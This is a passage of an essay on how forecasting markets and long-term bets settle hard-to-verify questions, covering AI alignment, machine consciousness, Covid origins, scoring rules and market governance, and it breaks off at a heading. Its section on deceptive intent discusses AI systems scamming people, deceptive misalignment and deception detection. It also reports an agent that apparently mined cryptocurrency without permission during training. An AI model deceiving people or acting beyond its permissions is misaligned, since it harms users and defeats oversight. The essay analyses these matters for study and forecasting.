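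Manifold's *Will artificial sentience be created by end of 2050?* requires a consensus of roughly 90% of experts. That is a much higher bar than the declaration question's, which fifteen believers in a field of thousands could meet. A commenter asked "How would we know?" and pointed out that even simulating every neuron of a sentient creature might not be enough.

### Alignment: the chance of success or the chance of an announcement

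The lowest forecasts are on alignment. In December 2024, 211 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* gave a 1% chance that it would be solved before "weak" AGI is created. The control problem is how to stop a very capable AI from acting against people's wishes, either by giving it the right goals or by restricting what it can do.

That 1% is separate from the chance that AI will turn out well. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, reports that the community then gave a 10% chance that people would consider the control problem solved before the first AGI, and a 59% chance that a superintelligent AI, if anyone created one, would lead to a good future. These forecasts are consistent, though different people may have answered the two questions. Researchers could solve the problem after the first AGI but before superintelligence, which would settle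 the control question "no". A system could also turn out to be safe without anyone having a solution that others recognised.

The answer also depends on whether the control problem is solved before AGI arrives, so news about either event changes the forecast. The essay describes a companion question that defines AGI as a single system meeting four criteria, of which the hardest is perhaps a text-only version of the Turing test. If forecasters start to expect such a system sooner, they should lower their probability that the control problem will be solved first, even if safety research is going as well as before.

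In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. A Metaculus user posted the second alignment question the same day, asking whether the company would announce success by 30 June 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and in June 2026 Metaculus showed a forecast of 1% from 218 people.

This 1% combines the chance that OpenAI succeeds and says so with the chance that it fails and claims success anyway. It excludes a success that OpenAI keeps quiet about, or one by another laboratory. The company also controls what it announces. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts how Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that traders had bet on, including "Web3" and "Staking". Armstrong later described this as trolling. OpenAI's executives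 could also settle the alignment question with one sentence, though a false claim would be much more embarrassing.

How two Manifold markets resolve depends heavily on OpenAI's willingness to speak. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* requires OpenAI to claim that it could start building a superintelligence today with its current methods and that the result would be safe. Twelve traders put the chance of this at 21% by 2030. On *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, 24 traders put the chance of the opposite statement, made after 2027, at 23%. Together, these prices imply at least a 56% chance that OpenAI makes neither statement, which would tell readers little about alignment.

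A third Manifold market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, was to settle "no" if OpenAI dissolved or significantly reorganised the team before it announced a breakthrough. A breakthrough that a former member made at another company would not count.

Some questions depend on agreement among experts rather than an announcement. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* becomes void if nobody has built AGI by 2050. Otherwise, its creator plans to decide mainly by asking three leading AIs whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a plan for keeping further progress safe. Ten traders put the probability of such agreement at 35%, conditional on AGI being built by then. The resolution would depend on truthful answers from AI systems that may themselves be unsafe.

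### Deceptive intent: what counts as proof

Questions about deception have to distinguish lies from mistakes. Metaculus asks whether an AI system will scam someone on its own initiative before 2030, and Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* copies the criteria. Credible sources must report that an AI deliberately tricked a real person out of at least $500. Judges infer intent "roughly as one would judge for a human scammer", from records of the system's step-by-step reasoning or from an unmistakable pattern of behaviour. Hallucinations, confusion, accidental bad advice and laboratory safety tests do not count.

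These careful criteria show that writers can define deceptive intent well enough for a question. But the question settles "yes" only if somebody finds the evidence. A system that deceives people without leaving a readable plan, or whose victims never notice, would not count toward a "yes". Nine traders put the probability of "yes" at 60%.

That 60% covers all AI systems together, so it can be high even if deception is extremely rare. If a million AI agents each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of committing a scam that met the criteria, the chance of at least one such scam would be 63%. Readers therefore learn very little from this number about whether a particular system means to deceive its developer.

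Manifold's *Will deceptive misalignment occur in any AI system before 2030?* can resolve YES without a victim, and evidence from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is accepted. The system must have shown in training that it understood what its developers wanted, and must then act as if it had a different, consistent goal. A system also counts if it uses its written reasoning to plan a deception. The creator acknowledges that such a system "would be bad at deception", so the systems that are worst at deceiving are the easiest to count. Eight traders put this question at 81%. The difference between 81% and 60% probably reflects the easier standard of proof rather than disagreement about AI.

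Forecasters can also ask whether a reliable test will exist. On Manifold's *AI honesty #3*, about tools for detecting deception from a system's internal workings by 2027, a trader objected that detecting deception unreliably is already easy. The creator replied that a tool with almost no false positives would settle the question "yes" if it caught 30% of deceptions and "no" if it caught 1%. In the stand-in formula, the 30% tool has a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate near zero. An alarm from it would be close to proof of deception, but if a developer thought a system 50% likely to be deceptive, getting no alarm would lower that only to 41%. A "yes" would therefore not mean that developers could certify a system as honest.

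A 2026 case shows the effect of default rules. A research team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an AI agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training (Axios, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, 2026). Sceptics suggested that an outside hacker or an employee might have been responsible. One Manifold market on the story was to settle "yes" unless significant evidence against the story appeared before 2028. Someone then opened another that would settle "yes" only if significant evidence for the story appeared. If nobody publishes further evidence, the first will settle "yes" and the second "no".

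### Who decides the unclear cases

Metaculus staff can resolve a question as "ambiguous" if it is unclear what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Neither result affects anyone's score. For a difficult case, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a panel that chooses the best resolution. This works well when informed people can agree after reading the evidence. If they can't, as with machine consciousness, the panel has to either call the question ambiguous or issue its members' opinions as a verdict.

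On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally settles it, though moderators can step in. This lets people ask about almost anything, but traders have to trust the creator, who may also be betting. The creator of the sentience question with the 90% bar reserved the right to bet on it. The creator of Manifold's *Will multiple credible sources claim GPT-5 is sentient?* promised not to trade because the criteria were too subjective. That creator gave examples of acceptable sources, including Chalmers, Long and the neurophilosopher Patricia Churchland, and said the bar would be higher for good faith than for expertise.

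Creators sometimes offer a market on whether somebody else's criteria have failed. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will settle after Metaculus resolves its own question on when general AI will arrive. The answer is "no" if the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system that led to that resolution AGI. Seven traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. Such a market is an easy way to warn readers that a stand-in may no longer match its target, and writers could attach one to any of the questions above.

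A more ambitious idea is a standing panel that any platform can use. Around 2020, a group called Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, made up of volunteer AI researchers. They were to settle questions that a simple check of the facts could not, such as whether somebody could have built a certain system with the technology of the day, even if nobody had. The organisers set no limit on the number of judges because they could choose the voters for each case at random.

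The council had apparently lapsed by December 2023. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes many questions that rely on a resolution council that someone would first have to set up. Some would be settled by the council's best estimate of a quantity that experts can research, such as the size of the largest training run. The list expresses more doubt about using a council to assess the risk that a much larger AI model would cause human extinction. It notes that the council would not necessarily have more information than the forecasters, so using its verdict to settle the question would defeat much of the purpose. For such questions, it recommends paying a forecasting group for its opinion and leaving the answers unscored.

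### Scoring flaws, old and new

Even a well-worded question can produce poor forecasts if the platform rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. The site averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question was open, which distorts forecasts when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question can stay open for two months, and a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening in the first month and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance in the second. Her honest forecast at the start is 75%. But her first-month forecast determines her whole score if the event happens that month, and only half of it otherwise. She therefore maximises her expected score by reporting 83%. Many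 questions about AI take this form, with a "yes" possible at any time before a deadline.

Sempere and Lawsen also showed that ranking people by their average Brier score encourages them to avoid uncertain questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. All four forecasts in the table on consciousness fall in this range.

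Forecasters could win points without doing any research by copying the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%. Whether the answer is yes or no, the copier's Brier score is lower, and therefore better, than the average of the other two scores. It is 0.36 against 0.40 if the answer is yes, and 0.16 against 0.20 if it is no. One of the researchers, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. People who do this rarely return to update, so they also slow the community forecast's response to news.

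Contests also gave forecasters a reason to keep quiet. The organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress had to require participants to publish comments, and a top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less after realising it was better not to share. Tournaments that paid only the top few places also encouraged forecasters to exaggerate, as did the prizes in many experiments on peer scoring.

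Metaculus has since replaced its old points with a "baseline" score, which compares a forecast with one made in total ignorance, and a "peer" score, which compares it with other forecasts on the same question. Both appear on the Metaculus question *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults answered "Yes"*, about whether sentient AI could ever be possible. It settled at 34.8%, and the forecast from 47 people was 38.6%. Metaculus calculates the peer score from the real outcome, so it differs from the peer scoring used for unverifiable questions.

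The new scores correct some of the flaws. A forecaster no longer has a reason to skip a question merely because it is uncertain, since her rivals find it just as hard. But forecasters can still gain by copying others. In the example above, a copier would also beat the average of the other two forecasters on a logarithmic score, whichever way the question settled. Any contest that compares forecasters still discourages them from sharing what they know, although Metaculus users can earn goodwill by doing so.

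Scoring rules also give forecasters little reason to refine forecasts near zero. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that someone who knows an event won't happen gains almost nothing by correcting a crowd that gives it 5%. At 1%, the same correction improves the Brier score by only 0.0001. Readers can take the 1% for the control problem as "very unlikely", but forecasters had little incentive to work out whether it should have been 2% or 0.1%.

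### Money tied up until the deadline

Betting real money gives traders a stronger reason to correct mistakes, but tying up that money until a question settles has a cost. In 2025, traders on Polymarket, a market that uses cryptocurrency, staked about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports the gain from betting on "no". A gain of 5.5% over a full year means buying a "no" share for 94.8 cents and receiving $1. The matching "yes" price of 5.2 cents looks like a one-in-19 chance of the Second Coming.

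Hardly any of that 5.2% "yes" price needs to come from belief that Christ would return. A trader who was certain that Christ would not return could have earned about 4% from US government bonds instead. She would therefore pay at most 96.2 cents for "no", so she would not bet against a "yes" price of 3.8%. The remaining 1.4 points are a modest reward for the risk that Polymarket might fail or settle the question wrongly. Some buyers of "yes" were presumably sincere, and others may have hoped to resell when holders of "no" wanted their cash back.

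In general, suppose a trader believes an event has probability p, can earn interest at an annual rate r elsewhere, and must wait t years. She profits by betting on "no" only if the "yes" price is above

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵗ

The table applies this to an event that she thinks has a 1% chance, with interest at 4%.

| Time until the deadline | "Yes" price below which she will not bet on "no" |
|---|---|
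| 1 month | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 4.8% |
| 5 years | 18.6% |
| 24 years | 61.4% |

Over 24 years, the distortion makes the price almost meaningless. Someone certain of either answer would pay no more than 39 cents for a share that pays $1 at the end. If a "yes" share cost between 39 and 61 cents, neither someone certain of "yes" nor someone certain of "no" would want to trade. An organiser could avoid this by paying interest on the stakes. Play money reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a Manifold trader who buys shares in the 2050 declaration market can't use the same money on a question that settles next month.

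### Settlement by token-holder vote

Someone also has to decide which traders get paid. At Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, a staff member applies the written criteria. On Polymarket, traders can challenge a proposed outcome twice. After the second challenge, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA stake their tokens and vote, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to those on the winning side.

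This is output agreement with money at stake, so each voter does best by joining the majority. Astral Codex Ten defends it by arguing that the truth is the most natural answer for voters to coordinate on. If an attacker buys tokens and votes for a false answer, others can profit by voting against the attack. UMA holders also want people to keep trusting the system, since their tokens would otherwise lose value.

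The defence failed in March 2025, in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. The two countries had seemed to reach a deal in February, but UMA voters decided that it did not qualify, and it then collapsed. According to Astral Codex Ten, a group holding "yes" shares waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, then repeatedly requested that the market be settled as "yes". Two minutes before voting ended, a Polymarket employee recommended "no". Voters almost always follow such recommendations, but they no longer had time to switch. Polymarket's representatives then changed their recommendation to match the vote, which finished at 99% for "yes".

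Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* places more blame on one large UMA holder who cast many "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds. On either account, the 99% shows how well voters predicted one another and would have been a poor guide to whether Ukraine had agreed to anything.

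The voters may also have bets of their own. Suppose voting with the losing side would cost a UMA holder $1,000, and she has $100,000 riding on the answer "no". A vote for "no" is worth the cost if it raises her chance of winning the bet by more than one percentage point, whatever she thinks the true answer is. The bets can be much larger than the total value of the tokens. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that traders exchanged $242 million over whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, when all the UMA in existence was worth $95 million.

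Journalists have since measured how often voters have such bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, summarised by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts. It found a voter with a financial stake in roughly one dispute in five, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. Barron's (2026) found voters with active bets in 36 of 50 randomly sampled disputes, and all of those voters had voted the way they had bet. The two estimates differ widely, perhaps because they cover different periods or count stakes differently. The matching votes don't prove dishonesty, since a person who sincerely thinks the answer is "no" will both bet and vote that way. But a court would still not let a judge with money on the verdict hear the case. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that people with large positions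 in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion".

Disputes are becoming more common. A Bloomberg analysis reported by Outlook Money counted 230 contracts settled this way in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, with more than $1 billion in trading between them. Astral Codex Ten replies to such stories that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month, so a few are bound to go wrong, and that most famous disputes are honest disagreements over unclear rules. That defence is fair for a system that mainly handles elections and sports results, where voters can look up what happened. Voters could not look up whether a machine is conscious, so each would do best by guessing how the largest token holders would vote.

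## Case histories of long-term bets

Two people who disagree about something hard to verify can also bet with each other, without a market or a vote. They need terms that both accept and someone to apply them. Several of these bets have run for 18 years or more, long enough for events to test the terms as well as the predictions.

### The Long Bets registry

In 2002 the Long Now Foundation, an American non-profit organisation that encourages long-term thinking, opened a public registry of such bets. Anyone can pay $50 to publish a prediction there, under their real name and with an argument for it. The prediction becomes a bet if somebody challenges it and the two agree on a stake. These are the main rules of Long Bets:

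- A bet runs for at least two years, with no upper limit, and must concern something important to society or science.
- Each side stakes at least $200, always at even odds.
- One side wins outright, and there are no partial wins.
- The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The foundation invests it in the meantime and keeps half the growth.
- If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, that ends the matter. Otherwise the foundation decides.

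The foundation reasons that bettors write clearer terms when one of them has to win outright. But someone who accepts an even-odds bet to raise money for her charity reveals only that she thinks her chance of winning is above 50%. Gwern, an essayist who reviewed the registry in 2017, points out that requiring even odds also prevents many bets. Two people who give an event 40% and 60% can bet on it, but two who give it 50% and 100% can't, because the one who says 50% expects to gain nothing. At odds of three to one, both would expect to profit.

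Long bets are also expensive. Gwern guessed that the foundation's fund earned at most 3% a year, compared with about 7% in the stock market. If a donor has a probability p of winning a bet that lasts t years, betting sends more to her charity than investing the stake and donating it later only if

2p × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ

She therefore needs a 54% chance of winning a two-year bet and a 73% chance of winning a ten-year one. For bets longer than about 18 years, she would do better to invest the money even if she were certain to win. People who make such bets probably have other motives, such as publicity, so we can't assume they expect to win.

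By February 2017 the registry had recorded only 29 bets. Gwern also found that expired predictions were false more than three times as often as they were true, although anyone willing to bet at even odds should expect to be right more than half the time.

The best-known bet on the registry had an outcome that anyone could calculate. The investor Warren Buffett bet Ted Seides, a fund manager, that an index of large American companies would outperform a selection of hedge funds over ten years. Buffett avoided the foundation's fund and kept the stakes in government bonds, then in shares of his own company. Seides conceded in May 2017, months early. He blamed the loss on the index doing unexpectedly well, though Gwern notes that its growth was about average historically.

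In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet Michio Kaku, a physicist who works on string theory, that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for superstring theory or any other unified theory of the forces of nature. The Long Now Foundation (2020) named Horgan the winner and explained that he had counted on the Nobel committee's insistence on experimental evidence.

A Nobel Prize is a strict proxy for the truth of a theory. The committee seldom honours a false theory, but it often passes over a true one for decades. Albert Einstein, for example, won for his work on light rather than for relativity. Horgan had predicted that nobody would find evidence for a unified theory, and the bet is a fair test of that prediction. It is a much weaker test of whether string theory is true, and Kaku still hopes that a particle accelerator will produce the evidence.

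### Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

The first bet on the registry, for $20,000, is about whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and the computer passes if the judges can't reliably tell that it is a machine. Turing did not say how long the conversations should last or who should judge them. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure for the bet:

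1. Kurzweil and Kapor each join a committee or appoint someone to it. Those two members choose a third, who should hold a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who are strangers to the judges and try to come across as human.
3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
4. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.
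5. The computer passes if it fools at least two judges and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The rules exclude foils with brain implants or genetic enhancements, but they omit a more basic detail, which is how many trials of this kind the computer has to pass. Each session must include at least three, and the committee will have to decide how many passes are enough.

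Even a perfect impersonator would need some luck, because if the judges could not tell the candidates apart, the computer would finish in the top half of the ranking only about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. But it may get several attempts. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an early session by raising the money for it, although the foundation need not hold more than two before the final one in 2029. A computer with an even chance of passing each session would pass at least one of three 88% of the time, and a poor impersonator with a 10% chance each time would do so 27% of the time.

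Forecasters disagree about whether Kurzweil will win his 2029 Turing test bet with Kapor. On Metaculus, 525 forecasters gave him an 85% chance by October 2025 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). A Manifold market on the same version of the test stood at 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which lists one user's markets. Some of the difference may come from doubts about whether anyone will organise the interviews. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* settles "yes" only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so an AI that fooled judges elsewhere would not count. Under the registry's rules, Kapor could also concede without a test.

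To pass, an AI must hide any ability that would seem superhuman. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* defends this requirement, arguing that Turing and Kapor both knew that imitating a person takes much more than intelligence. The extra difficulty was meant to remove all doubt about any machine that passed. The test would therefore rarely pass a machine that lacked human-level intelligence, but it may also fail many that have it. It also matters less to researchers than it did in 2002. They largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge University.

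A win for Kurzweil would resolve only part of his disagreement with Kapor. In Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor argues that a computer without human experiences cannot fool a clever judge, and that it cannot get the necessary knowledge from books because people never write most of it down. If a computer passed the test, that would be strong evidence against both claims, but it would not show that the computer had experiences of its own. Kurzweil accepts this, and writes that any objective test of subjective experience depends on philosophical assumptions. He expects people to treat such machines as if they were conscious, which he calls a political prediction rather than a philosophical position.

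Kurzweil could also win for the wrong reason. He expected engineers to reach human-level AI by sending tiny scanners into the brain and copying its methods. Today's language models learned mainly from text, which is much closer to the route Kapor thought would fail.

### Koch and Chalmers on the neural basis of consciousness

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness, meaning specific brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. They made the bet informally at a conference in Germany. Koch conceded in June 2023 at a conference in New York.

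The most important new evidence was an experiment that supporters of rival theories had helped to design. Researchers recorded the brain activity of about 250 people as they looked at images. According to integrated information theory, activity at the back of the brain should have stayed synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Supporters of global workspace theory expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared, and another when it disappeared. The researchers found neither the lasting synchrony nor the second burst. Each theory passed some of its other tests, but neither did well enough for Koch to claim that the field had found the signature of consciousness.

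Chalmers won a bet about whether researchers would find a neural signature of consciousness by 2023. The result doesn't show that there is no signature to find, and Koch offered to bet on the next 25 years. Neither outcome would have tested Chalmers's best-known argument, that even a complete list of such signatures would not explain why brain activity comes with experience at all.

The word "clear" could have caused a dispute. A stubborn loser might have pointed to the tests that one theory passed and argued that the signature was clear enough. The bet ended amicably because Koch chose not to make that argument.

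### Kelly and Sale on the collapse of civilisation

Kirkpatrick Sale, a critic of modern technology, was less willing to concede. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, interviewed Sale and bet him $1,000 that in 2020 the world would not even be close to the collapse Sale had predicted. They agreed on three signs of collapse: a worldwide currency crash, significant warfare between rich and poor, and environmental disasters of some size. Both men gave their cheques to William Patrick, a book editor who had worked with each of them, and made him the judge.

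At the end of 2020, Patrick ruled for Kelly on the economic question and for Sale on the environmental one, and found the warfare question hard to decide. He named Kelly the overall winner by a narrow margin, but Sale rejected the verdict.

The decision was surprisingly close, given that most people would have said civilisation had plainly not collapsed. The terms of the bet made it hard to judge. If all three disasters had to strike together, Kelly won easily. But he had bet that the world would not be "even close", so Patrick had to decide how close wildfires and rising seas had brought it. Both bettors could see the same facts in 2020. They disagreed about how to describe them, and neither had a reason to accept a third person's description.

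### Loeb and Shermer on alien life

Bettors can avoid relying on one editor by naming institutions instead. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb has bet Michael Shermer, founder of the magazine *Skeptic*, $1,000 that scientists will confirm alien life by the end of 2030. Particle.news' *Avi Loeb Accepts Michael Shermer’s $1,000 Long Bets Challenge on Alien Confirmation* reports that Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence or alien biological life.

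This rule makes a false alarm unlikely, since a scientific body would risk its reputation by announcing aliens too soon. But two of the three bodies are agencies of the same government, so one political decision could silence or encourage both. Loeb could also win if microbes were found on Mars, even if he were wrong about what interests him most. His case rests partly on 3I/ATLAS, an object that entered the solar system from interstellar space.

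If the evidence is suggestive but disputed in 2030, the bodies will probably say nothing and Shermer will win. Two other bettors have tried a similar rule on a question with disputed evidence.

### Four attempts to settle the origin of COVID-19

Scientists disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spread naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The question has an answer, and someone may know it, but the Chinese authorities have released little information. People have tried to settle bets on the virus's origin in at least four ways.

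| Attempt | What settles it | Result | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bet between two scientists | Statements by public health agencies | Counted as no leak | Predicting whether agencies will take a position |
| A $100,000 debate | The verdicts of two paid judges | Natural origin | Persuading two people |
| A Manifold market | Its creator reaching 98% confidence | Open, at 25% for a leak in April 2026 | Predicting what will convince the creator |
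| A bet on expert opinion | A later poll of superforecasters | Natural origin | Predicting whether opinion will shift |

In 2017, before the pandemic, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 on the Long Bets registry that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, in an event starting by the end of 2020. Bioerror meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The terms named the organisations that would count the casualties, and they counted people who needed hospital treatment as casualties. But they did not specify who would decide what had caused an outbreak.

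COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties, so the bet depended on what had caused the pandemic. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) that both men still agreed at once to wait for better evidence. Within months, the possibility of a laboratory leak gained much more serious attention.

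Rees and Pinker could have waited forever to settle their bet, so in 2022 they adopted a criterion from Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved "no", after 588 forecasters had put the chance of a yes at 1%, so Pinker won.

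The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* reports that just before the deadline, Pinker expected to win even though he put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak. The science writer Matt Ridley, who wrote the article, explains that the agencies would stay silent anyway because most had expressed no view and had no reason to, China's would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed.

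By the stand-in formula, the result should barely change anyone's mind. If a leak was 60% likely and there was a 1% chance that two agencies would endorse that explanation, the hit rate (the chance they would endorse it if it were true) was at most 1.7%. The lack of an endorsement should therefore lower belief in a leak by at most 0.4 percentage points, from 60% to 59.6%. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021), a stand-in based on intelligence agencies instead of doctors, also ended at 1% and resolved "no".

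In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) defends the settlement without claiming that it answers the question. He writes that a scientist should keep adjusting her confidence as evidence arrives, while a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline. He and Rees had not expected a catastrophe with such an ambiguous cause, and they needed a way to end a bet that had proved too vague to settle.

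### A debate before two judges

Rootclaim, a company that uses probability calculations to answer disputed questions, had concluded that COVID-19 was much more likely to have come from a lab leak than from a natural origin. Its founder, Saar Wilf, agreed to a $100,000 debate with Peter Miller, who argued for a natural origin. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the contestants jointly chose two judges, one with a background in bacteriology and immunology and the other an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of the three sessions, each side argued for an hour and a half, and then both answered questions for three hours.

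Both judges decided in favour of a natural origin. They had studied the evidence far more thoroughly than most panels, and both contestants had accepted them in advance. The debate also influenced people with no stake in it, as the probability of a lab leak on Manifold fell by 13 points when the recordings came out and by another 12 when Astral Codex Ten published its review.

But a debate rewards contestants for persuading two people within a few weeks. Quick answers and thorough preparation help contestants do that whether or not they are right. The judges' verdicts were also final, so Miller would keep the money even if laboratory records later proved a leak.

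Astral Codex Ten suggests that Wilf could make a better case for Rootclaim's method by training five other people to use it. If all five independently reached the same answers to hard questions, sceptics would have more reason to trust it. Their agreement would show that the method gives consistent answers, though all five could still have learned the same mistake from Wilf.

### Waiting until someone is almost certain

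Isaac King, who created Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*, will settle the market only once he has examined the notable evidence from both sides, is more than 98% confident of an answer, and sees little prospect of further evidence soon. He expects this to take many years, and if he never becomes confident enough, the market will stay open indefinitely. He has promised to consult the traders before deciding and not to bet on the market himself. Manifold lends traders their play money back after a few months, so they can use it elsewhere while they wait.

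If King's confidence is well calibrated, a verdict from him should be wrong no more than about one time in 50. But he may never give one, and when a question is void without decisive evidence, its price depends on which answer would be easier to prove. A trader who thinks a leak is 30% likely should forecast 56% if she expects King to be three times as likely to reach a verdict after a leak as after a natural origin, and 12.5% if she expects the reverse. The market's 25% could therefore come from traders with different views about the virus's origin.

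Miller, who won the Rootclaim debate, wrote on Manifold that nobody could disprove the leak theory because its supporters could always blame another laboratory. Another trader replied that Miller should then sell his "no" shares, since he was betting on a disproof he considered impossible. Miller answered that traders were betting on whether King would reach 98% confidence, not on whether everyone would give up the theory. Miller read the rules correctly, but on his reading the price depends on King's judgment as well as on the virus's origin.

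### Betting on whether opinion will move

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the most lucrative of these bets in 2024 and revealed it in August 2026. He bet that new evidence over the next two years would not lead superforecasters to favour a lab leak as the origin of Covid. The forecasting company Good Judgment had already surveyed superforecasters on this question in *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), and they exchanged more than 750 comments. In a new poll, superforecasters again favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier. Alexander won $250,000, and Miller won a similar amount.

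In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, Alexander admits that the merits of the COVID-19 argument were at most half his reason for the bet. He was also betting that decisive evidence about a controversial event rarely appears four to six years later, and that people rarely change their minds without it.

Someone certain of a leak would have been unwise to accept these terms unless they also expected evidence to emerge. Suppose the superforecasters began by giving a leak a 25% chance. If they expected conclusive evidence within two years, they should have seen a 25% chance that it would convince them of a leak. If they expected no new evidence, that chance was close to zero, whatever had happened in Wuhan. The bet shows that their opinion was stable, which we would expect whether they were right or wrong.

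### AI bets on milestones

People who disagree about AI often try to avoid these problems by listing tasks that a machine can or can't do. In 2022 Elon Musk predicted human-level AI by 2029, and the psychologist Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, with five such tasks as the test. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other people added money until the pool reached $500,000. Kelly, who co-founded the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Musk did not reply.

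One of the five tasks was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, which sounded very remote in 2022. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude released four years later was in such a form, but it was a new proof rather than a conversion of a published one. Someone would also have to decide how many proofs an AI must convert, and from which fields, to show that it can convert "arbitrary" proofs.

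Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, concerns what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone and may take months. A task counts if it is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no system has attempted it.

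The feasibility clause stops the result from depending on whether a company cares about a task. It also makes the judges' job harder, because they may have to estimate whether a system that nobody built would have worked. Brundage stands to lose ten times as much as Marcus, so the terms, unlike even odds, give some information about his confidence. Purely as a gamble, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning.

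In 2022 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered the most measurable of these bets, against people who expected dangerously capable AI within a few years. They bet at even odds that no more than one milestone on a list would occur by the start of 2026. The list included a score of 90% on the MATH benchmark and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Barnett conceded in 2023, and AI systems had reached both of these milestones by the summer of 2025.

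Unlike most people who lose long-term bets, Barnett said he had been wrong about the underlying question. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that he had underestimated the pace of AI progress. He also expected to lose because he had not thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extrapolated existing trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a great deal. Someone who shared his original doubts about dangerous AI could have studied those trends and bet against him.

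## Three draft questions: machine consciousness, alignment success and deceptive intent

Barnett and Besiroglu could base their bet on test scores and medals because someone would publish the results. A question writer who wants a probability for machine consciousness, alignment success or deceptive intent must first choose what will count as evidence, then look for events that would satisfy the question's wording but not what it was meant to capture.

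### Machine consciousness

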